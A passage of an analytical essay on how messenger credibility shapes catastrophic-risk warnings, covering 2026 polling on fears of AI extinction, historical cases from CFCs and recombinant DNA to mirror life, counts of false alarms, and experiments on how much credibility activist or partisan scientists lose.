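The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind. When someone voices a fear and others repeat it, the fear becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein also thought some people join in to protect their reputations, because they don't want to seem indifferent to what worries everyone else. Lichtenberg stresses that the original claim need not be false. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily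 as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton.

Borrowing another commentator's term, paddo calls the replies from Coxon's colleagues a "preference cascade", in which people see others revealing beliefs they had kept quiet and then reveal their own. Coxon had claimed that senior people at AI companies "express fear privately" but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. The replies are good evidence that many people at the companies are afraid, because Hubinger and Wang could confirm their own beliefs and Wang wrote that the fear was common among her peers.

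They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and the colleagues who agreed with him work at the same few companies and have probably read many of the same arguments. Several people who reached a belief together may add little to what one of them could tell us, as with Goldman's guru and his followers. People who disagreed with Coxon also had less reason to say so publicly while the thread was popular.

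### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

A view count doesn't measure how many people believed Coxon, and polls are only partial evidence. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, three months before Coxon resigned. In the survey, 27% said "it's likely humanity would go extinct because of AI", but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

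A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two political issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the share was about one in eighteen. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue. An organisation could therefore convince much of the public that its warning was true without many people basing their vote on it.

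Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Wennerberg suggests the messengers are partly to blame. He believes AI safety researchers are sincere but discuss human extinction in such calm, technical language that other people find it hard to believe they mean it. He says most people who expected to die within a few years would be out of their minds with fear. If he is right, the measured tone that makes experts seem competent could also make them seem less sincere.

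After Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults a milder question. Thirty-eight per cent were "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% who were at least somewhat concerned in September cannot be compared directly with the June poll's 27% for fear of extinction, because a person who thinks extinction unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could happen, and the June poll covered only registered voters.

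Quinnipiac University Poll asked another of its questions in both March and September. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which the pollsters describe as little changed. Coxon's thread and the Hugging Face incident both happened between the two polls, but neither seems to have had much lasting effect on this opinion. People could still have become more afraid of extinction, since the question was only about daily life.

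The same poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Those leaders are among the best-known people to have warned of extinction, so the public can evidently worry about what they are building without trusting them. Distrust may even have helped Coxon, who mainly accused the leaders of two companies of behaving irresponsibly.

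People's concern extended to what companies should be allowed to do. Given four options, 30% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and someone who favours a slowdown when a pollster asks may never mention it to a politician.

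The clearest evidence of change is among liberals between 2023 and 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, although they had lived through the same resignations, open letters and advances in AI. In the Economist/YouGov survey of 18 to 21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

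## How warnings from small groups and from established scientists turned out

Nobody can yet tell whether the warnings that AI will cause extinction are right. Older warnings about other technologies are easier to judge, because some of the dangers have since appeared and others have not. If people are right to discount messengers with little standing, those messengers should have been wrong more often than established scientists and institutions.

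The table sorts six warnings by who gave them and whether the danger was real. "Marginal" means the messenger had no standing in the relevant field, whether people considered them fringe or had never heard of them.

| | Danger was real | Danger was absent or much smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| Established messenger | CFCs and the ozone layer (1974) | Recombinant DNA (1974), swine flu (1976) |
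| Marginal messenger | Asbestos (1898) | Self-replicating nanomachines (1986, so far), black holes from a particle collider (2008) |

A more recent warning, about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, does not yet belong in any of these cells.

### Two alarms from the summer of 1974

American scientists published two famous warnings within a month of each other in 1974. In June the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued in *Nature* that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues wrote to *Science* about recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins, might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

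Both groups had good credentials. Rowland had been the first head of the chemistry department at the University of California, Irvine, though Molina had only recently finished his doctorate. Berg's group was a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that included James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA.

Berg's group asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments, and they did. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to agree on rules for resuming the work. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health issued rules in June 1976 that classified experiments by risk. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the Asilomar meeting, often remembered as a model of scientists governing themselves, was "incredibly messy and human". By his account,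 the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

The danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared. In 1979 government scientists reported that mice did not become infected when they swallowed bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium also survived poorly in the human gut. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules, and Watson argued publicly against the restrictions he had helped bring about. Companies have since used the technique to make insulin and many other drugs without causing any known epidemic.

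Rowland and Molina were right that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but they had a much harder time being believed. CFC manufacturers attacked the theory, and an aerosol trade magazine speculated that Rowland worked for Soviet intelligence. The National Academy of Sciences supported the chemists' main argument in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC sprays two years later. Worldwide limits came only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

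The sources of the two warnings gave little reason to trust one more than the other, and the reception didn't show which was accurate either. Scientists quickly heeded the exaggerated warning from Berg's group, which had mostly asked fellow researchers to delay their own experiments. Rowland and Molina's warning was accurate, but industry fought it because they wanted other people to give up a profitable product.

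### The swine flu that never came back

Governments, as well as scientists, can raise false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes one that began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu made twelve soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Leading flu experts met President Ford and voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

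Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. The government paid $83 million in compensation to people who said the vaccine had harmed them.

The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's health research group had told Congress that everyone was being too alarmist. The group was right and the official experts were wrong, but it was denying a danger rather than warning of one. It had also hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, so its reasoning was not a good example to follow. Two small studies gave better reasons to doubt the danger. One deliberately infected six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms.

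Hansen and Tickner do not think the vaccination decision was clearly unreasonable, given how many people a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic could have killed. A warning can be a false alarm even if the people who gave it used the available evidence well.

### Nanomachines and "grey goo"

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-copying machines might one day outcompete bacteria and consume the living world, a possibility people called "grey goo". Drexler had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but did not yet have a doctorate, and he wrote for the general public about machines that nobody could build. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute, a small nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology and tried to prepare people for its dangers.

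Drexler's idea reached a much larger audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated it in *Wired* magazine. Established nanotechnology researchers were hostile. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place atoms one at a time. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. Smalley's field depended on public funding, so he had a reason to distance it from doomsday stories, but his chemical objection still deserved an answer.

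Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the government in 2004. They found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and thought regulators should give more attention to ordinary nanoparticles, some of which might be toxic.

Drexler changed his mind about part of the danger that same year. He and Chris Phoenix argued in an article that factories could make things atom by atom without self-replicating machines. A runaway replicator would therefore exist only if someone built it deliberately, and they were more worried about new weapons. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

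People who dismissed the warning in 1986 were right that there was no urgent danger. For now, the warning is a false alarm about accidents with foreseeable technology. Whether it is right about anything beyond that is still unknown, because nobody has built the machines and tested what they would do.

### Black holes in the courtroom

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish writer, asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, smashes protons together at record energies. Wagner and Sancho said it might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Neither held a position in particle physics, and Wagner had raised similar fears about an American collider in 1999.

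The court dismissed the case that September because it had no jurisdiction, so the judge did not have to decide whether the physics was right. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had already published a safety review. Their main argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing the same kind of collisions on Earth for billions of years.

Readers can check the central calculation. In the collider, two protons meet head-on with 7,000 units of energy each (the unit is a billion electronvolts), and all 14,000 units are available to make new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a proton that is standing still, most of its energy goes into pushing the wreckage forward. The energy available is only about

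√(2 × E × 0.94)

where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and 0.94 is the energy contained in the mass of a proton. To match the collider, E therefore has to be

14,000² / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 100 million units

Cosmic rays with at least this much energy are rare, but they have been hitting the Earth throughout its long history. The reviewers estimated that these collisions had already repeated the collider's entire planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

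A good objection to this argument is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would probably pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see such stars that are billions of years old, and these would not have survived if cosmic rays could create black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth.

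Most of the reviewers worked at CERN and had an obvious interest in seeing the machine run. Someone who judged the claims only by who made them would have had to choose between outsiders without expertise and experts with a conflict of interest. Astronomers elsewhere had found the old stars cited as evidence, so that evidence did not depend on CERN's honesty. The collider has been colliding protons at record energies since 2010 without harming the public.

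### A marginal messenger who was right

Unlike the cases above, the early history of asbestos includes an outsider who was right about a danger. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope.

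Deane worked for the government and nobody thought she was a crank, but she was a junior official and not a doctor, in a service that had only recently begun to employ women. Britain did not regulate asbestos dust until the 1930s and did not ban asbestos completely until 1999, by which time it had killed many thousands of people.

Deane was warning of a disease among workers, not the end of civilisation. No obscure group has correctly predicted that a technology would kill most of humanity, and there could not be such a case on record, since few people would have survived to record it. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that obscure groups are always wrong about extinction.

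### The first warnings about mirror life

The closest real counterpart to the soil bacterium in the invented example is a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules differ from their mirror images in the way a left hand differs from a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed.

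In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria that entered the body through a cut or the gut. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria would struggle to use some natural foods, but they could grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out fatal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

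Others had seen the problem earlier. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 1992 letter in *Science*, which said that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Its writers, whom Ornes identifies as chemists at Purdue University, wanted scientists to think about this before they started building mirror life. *Wired* published a similar warning in 2010. Biologists paid little attention to either, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told Ornes that the argument had been almost entirely theoretical 20 years earlier.

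In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and building mirror bacteria was among their favourites. No specialist in immunity or infectious disease attended. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work on mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

### From a grant-maker's files to the pages of *Science*

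Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run, had been collecting research on biological catastrophes since around 2016. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied mirror life among other risks.

Esvelt became alarmed but knew that he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described his fears to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake, but Relman could not find one. Esvelt then took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not find one either. Part of the idea was new to each of them.

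From late 2023 a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. But the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, and the receptors that detect invaders are themselves handed. Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited John Glass, who had spent two decades working on synthetic cells. Glass told Ornes that "the more this went on, the more I started feeling ill".

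Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, US research agencies, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. In December 2024 it released a 299-page technical report and a short article in *Science* by 38 scientists from ten countries. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They thought someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The *Science* article recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. It did not recommend new limits on research into most individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs.

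Journalists highlighted the group's standing early in their articles. Zimmer (2024) opened his report in The New York Times with a warning from "38 prominent biologists", and Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* mentioned Nobel laureates in its first paragraph.

The scientists' warning also went against their own interests. JCVI, the research institute where Glass works, pointed out that several of them had once hoped to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had shared the 2019 grant. Coxon had also condemned work he had helped to do, but Adamala and her colleagues published a detailed argument that other specialists could examine.

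The warning about mirror-image life failed in 1992 and succeeded in 2024. It probably helped a great deal that more eminent people gave it the second time, but the danger had also become less remote, because chemists had learned to make long mirror-image molecules and biologists had moved closer to building ordinary cells from scratch. The 2024 group also examined immunity and ecology in detail, whereas the chemists in 1992 had raised the problem only briefly.

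### How much the agreement of 38 scientists is worth

Goldman's test for a list of endorsers is whether each of them might have rejected the claim. The mirror-life group does fairly well on this test. Its members came from different fields and tried to find mistakes in the argument, and Adamala and colleagues say most of them were sceptical at first. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than 38 signatures on a statement somebody else had written would be.

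A paper signed by 38 scientists is weaker evidence than 38 separate investigations, because the scientists talked to each other for months and relied on one another's expertise. People who remained unconvinced also had less reason to sign, and the list of authors doesn't show how many there were.

The same organisations have also paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy supported the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* and later the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit the scientists set up to continue the discussion. According to an announcement of the report, the fund's other backers were the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison. The fund asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to hold a workshop on the subject.

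The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a range of opinions among that workshop's participants, one of whom said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Participants also disagreed about how a mirror organism would fare in the wild and how quickly an immune system would respond to one.

Other scientists are more dismissive. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Some critics point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. One expert in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism.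 That is a good reason not to panic, but it does not refute the warning, because the group that issued it had itself said the danger was at least a decade away.

Open Philanthropy paid for someone to investigate the claim, and more eminent scientists examined it privately before the public heard about it. If Open Philanthropy had published its own report in 2019, critics would probably have pointed to its links with effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to give where they can do the most good and that many people distrust. This kind of inquiry can solve the nonprofit's problem in the soil example, because specialists vet the warning and then give it in their own names. But it takes years, so it would be little use against a danger expected next spring.

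### Where mirror life stands in 2026

Institutions have responded quickly, considering that mirror cells do not yet exist. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating them. The Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks.

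Mirror life was still strictly hypothetical in July 2026, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not think anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on research that might help detect mirror organisms if they ever appeared.

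The main dispute is over where research should stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes (ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins), because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes to make medicines more efficiently. He thinks making a mirror organism would be much harder than making a mirror ribosome, and he opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Zhu works on mirror molecules himself, so he has something to lose from a ban, but he also knows more than most people about how hard they are to make.

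The group has therefore persuaded many institutions to act on a warning that may still turn out to be a false alarm. The warning was not fringe when the public first heard it.

### Counting alleged false alarms

A few selected cases cannot show how often warnings are wrong, so Hansen and Tickner tried to count the false alarms. They found 88 cases that critics of regulation and others had called false alarms, and compared each with later reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. Most concerned chemicals, food or medicine.

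A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists had since become highly confident (at least 67% sure) that the suspected danger did not exist. The table shows how all 88 cases were classified.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
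| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, a disease of maize, and food treated with radiation. The 28 real dangers included the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had treated as an exaggerated scare. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent precautions.

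The 4 false alarms among the 88 cases, less than 5%, don't give the chance that a warning is false, because other cases remain uncertain or unregulated. Excluding the 13 cases that critics had framed too narrowly or that involved a trade-off leaves 75. If every uncertain and unregulated case eventually proved to be a real danger, 4 of the 75 would be false alarms, or 5%. If all of them proved false, there would be 47, or 63%. Neither extreme is likely, and the count doesn't show where between them the true figure lies.

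Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if it led to regulation, which limits what their cases can show about messengers. In 1998 a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, a prestigious medical journal, suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no government restricted the vaccine. The rule also excludes any warning that officials ignored, the kind that marginal groups are most likely to have given. All four confirmed false alarms had official support, but they could not have been counted without it.

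Hansen and Tickner started from warnings that somebody had called false, not from a complete list, so they would have missed the warnings that everyone accepted and those that everyone forgot. They admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also suggest that there may be few false alarms partly because regulators are slow and demand strong evidence before they act. If so, a low number reflects regulators' caution more than the reliability of the people who warn them.

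Mistakes about saccharin also do far less harm than mistakes about a technology that much of the economy might use. The government only had to put a label on the sweetener, and companies developed alternatives. Acting on every warning could be sensible for food additives but very harmful for AI or biotechnology.

### Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras

In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters but nobody believed her. In their book *Warnings* (2017), the former US security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked for modern Cassandras. Clarke himself had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001.

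Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told US regulators for years that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. He had little standing with them, but he had a calculation they could check. It showed that Madoff's claimed strategy would have required more stock options than existed in the whole market.

Clarke and Eddy used such cases to draw up four groups of criteria for deciding which lone warnings deserve attention. The table gives the main criteria.

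| What to examine | Signs that people may be ignoring a sound warning |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before, or it sounds outlandish |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, or the subject is too complex for them |
| The person warning | Has proven expertise, relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible |
| The critics | Have careers or beliefs at stake, lack relevant expertise, or say it is too early to act |

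Clarke and Eddy also found that the people they admired were often anxious and sometimes abrasive, which made them easier to dismiss. This finding is useful to officials who would otherwise judge a warning by the manners of the person giving it.

But many of the signs of a sound warner would fit a crank equally well. Wagner's warning about black holes sounded outlandish and had no precedent, and his critics had careers at stake. A sign is only useful if it is more common among people who are right than among people who are wrong. As an invented example, suppose 80% of sound warners and 70% of cranks are anxious. Learning that someone is anxious then multiplies the odds that they are right by 80/70, or about 1.1. If 90% of sound warners but only 20% of cranks have proven expertise, learning that someone has it multiplies the odds by 4.5.

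Clarke and Eddy could not calculate such figures because they studied only people who had been right, with no comparison group of similar people who had been wrong. Expertise and good data are probably the best signs for telling the two groups apart. Wagner had neither, while the mirror-life scientists had plenty of expertise but little direct data. An official who cannot assess expertise herself still has to find someone she trusts to do it.

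The book ends with warnings that nobody could yet check, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI. The criteria are harder to apply to him than to Markopolos, because there is no agreed field in which he could have proved his expertise and no equivalent of the options market to check his claims against.

### The warnings that nobody remembers

Clarke and Eddy's selection problem affects almost every argument from history. People write books about outsiders who were right, because those stories are surprising and have a moral, but hardly anyone writes about pamphlets that wrongly predicted a disaster.

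Suppose that marginal groups issue 1,000 warnings in a century and that 10 are right. Historians later describe 8 of those 10, but only 4 of the 990 that were wrong. A reader who looks up the history will find 12 cases and see that the groups were right in two-thirds of them, when they were right in only 1% of all their warnings. These figures are invented, but the distortion will occur whenever being right makes an outsider much easier to remember.

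The bias can also work against outsiders. If an established scientist repeats a marginal group's warning years later, people may remember only the scientist. The chemists who wrote about mirror life in 1992 could easily have been forgotten if the 2024 group had not cited earlier concerns. Other outsiders may have been right about harms that nobody traced to their cause.

The public record may make established bodies' warnings look less reliable than they are. Their false alarms cost money and lead to official inquiries, as the swine flu warnings did, while routine safety warnings that prevent accidents rarely make the news.

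A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the new century began. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been real. Countries that had done much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on old software and could use repairs that others had paid for.

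If every country had stopped making CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole might never have appeared, and critics could have accused Rowland and Molina of destroying an industry over a computer model. The two chemists became famous partly because governments took so long to act.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a warning was right after people have heeded it, without letting the disaster happen. The experiments on mice are better evidence that recombinant DNA was safe than the absence of an epidemic is, because the restrictions could have prevented one. Atmospheric scientists could likewise measure chlorine destroying ozone while countries were cutting their use of CFCs.

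The warning about mirror life will be harder to judge, because if the moratorium holds, the lack of a catastrophe will not show who was right. Researchers could learn part of the answer by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which does not require a living mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying such interactions, and some of their critics want similar experiments.

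## Whether protest and militancy damage an organisation's credibility

The scientists who warned about mirror life briefed governments in private and then published in *Science*. Other people with a warning march, block roads or get arrested. Suppose the police arrest the director of the soil nonprofit for blocking trucks on their way to a field trial. More people will hear about the bacterium, but they may come to see her as an activist rather than a specialist, and think less of anyone else who gives the same warning.

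Most of the research on this concerns climate change, and much of it tests individual scientists rather than organisations.

### Scientists who argue for a policy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility by taking a position. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read about "Dave Wilson", a fictional climate scientist or television meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. According to PsyPost, one post reported a recent finding, one described the risks of climate change, and one gave the pros and cons of different policies. Of the other three, one called for action in general terms, one for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power stations, and one for more nuclear power stations.

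Only the nuclear post made Wilson less credible. The coal post just as clearly demanded a particular policy, so people were not simply objecting to advocacy. Pacific Standard points out that nuclear power was more controversial. Readers may also have thought that a climate scientist knows what coal does to the climate but has no special knowledge of reactors. If so, the nonprofit's containment specialists would risk little credibility by asking governments to halt the trials, and more by telling farmers which fertiliser to use instead.

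*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's colleagues, concludes only that Americans have "at least some tolerance" for advocacy by scientists, and a Facebook post is a very mild form of advocacy.

### Scientists who join a protest

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. Only ordinary citizens took part in some versions, while in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest or joined it.

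Fraser's involvement did not make readers more opposed to drilling, more supportive of the activists or more generous when they could donate part of a possible $100 prize to a climate charity. It did not reduce their trust in environmental scientists generally either. The results were about 38 times more likely if his involvement had no effect on that trust than if it had some effect.

For trust in Fraser himself, the corresponding figure was 1.85, which is very weak evidence. Readers of the citizens-only article had never heard of him, so the researchers could not ask them whether they trusted him. The experiment therefore compares a scientist who joins a protest with one who praises it, and cannot show how either compares with a scientist who stays out of it.

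In the first study in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave interviews and public talks. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, against 5.65) but agreed with both scientists about equally.

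In the second study, which had 636 participants, the activist scientist had recently been arrested for blocking trains, while the other scientist taught and organised lectures. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, rating it 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for the other scientist's field.

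People thought the arrested scientist cared slightly less about the environment than the one who taught, and they rated her more hypocritical. One might have expected the arrest at least to show that she meant what she said. Wennerberg, for example, thought that AI researchers' calm tone made their fear of extinction hard to believe.

The second study probably exaggerates the loss of credibility. The teacher's profile described her as openly answering questions and giving "evidence-based information", while the activist's profile had no such praise, which could explain some of the gap. Each person also read both profiles, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be for someone who read about one scientist in a newspaper.

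The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines. Mild advocacy barely reduced credibility in Kotcher's experiment, while in other experiments rallies reduced it a little and an arrest reduced it more. Dablander and colleagues found no clear difference between endorsing a protest and joining it, but people may already have found Fraser less credible for endorsing it. In the second study by Thürmer and colleagues, the arrest lowered credibility more among people who did not call themselves activists (1.8 points) than among those who did (0.8 points). If the nonprofit's director were arrested, she would lose the most credibility with people she had not yet convinced.

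### Scientists who show their politics

Scientists can look partisan because of what they post online, even if they never join a protest. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,704 Americans to rate fictional scientists whose Twitter biographies and posts suggested different political leanings. They also randomly varied each scientist's field, seniority, gender and university. They got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people. The table shows how credible people found each type of scientist compared with a politically neutral one.

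| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Most of the loss of credibility comes from people on the other side, much as Spanish mayors ignored advice from think tanks they opposed. But Republicans also found strongly Republican scientists less credible, so sharing the audience's politics does not always prevent the loss. Affiliation with a well-known university made scientists more credible in general, but made strongly Republican scientists less so.

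People were also less willing to read what partisan scientists wrote, by 42% if the scientist was a strong Republican and 11% if the scientist was a strong Democrat. Alabrese and colleagues showed similar profiles to 135 journalists, who were 40% less likely to want a Republican scientist's opinion piece in a newsletter. The figure for Democrats was 2%, which could easily be chance, though many of the journalists were liberal. An organisation that looks partisan can therefore lose part of its audience before they judge its argument.

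These penalties are larger than anything Kotcher found, probably because the profiles showed a side in politics as well as an opinion about a policy. Readers can guess a scientist's views on many subjects from a strongly partisan post, but not from a statement that he wants less coal. Kotcher also ran his experiment ten years earlier, which may explain some of the difference. In a further test, on economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely sharing research on a politically charged subject could reduce credibility among people who disliked its implications. Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives since 2023, so warnings about AI could start to reduce a messenger's credibility in the same way, even if the messenger never mentions a party.

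### How militants affect moderate groups

An organisation that avoids protest can still worry about what others do in the name of its cause. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect of a movement's most extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. The effect could be positive, if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the extremists do.

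Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with two experiments. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal-rights group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Its tactics, which the researchers varied separately, were either peaceful marches or a militant mix of blocking traffic, pouring animal blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups, and the militant group damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars.

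| Rating of the moderate group | After a peaceful group | After a militant group |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Each of these gains is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal-rights experiment, militant tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderate group's gain. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff that fit this result. In those experiments, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

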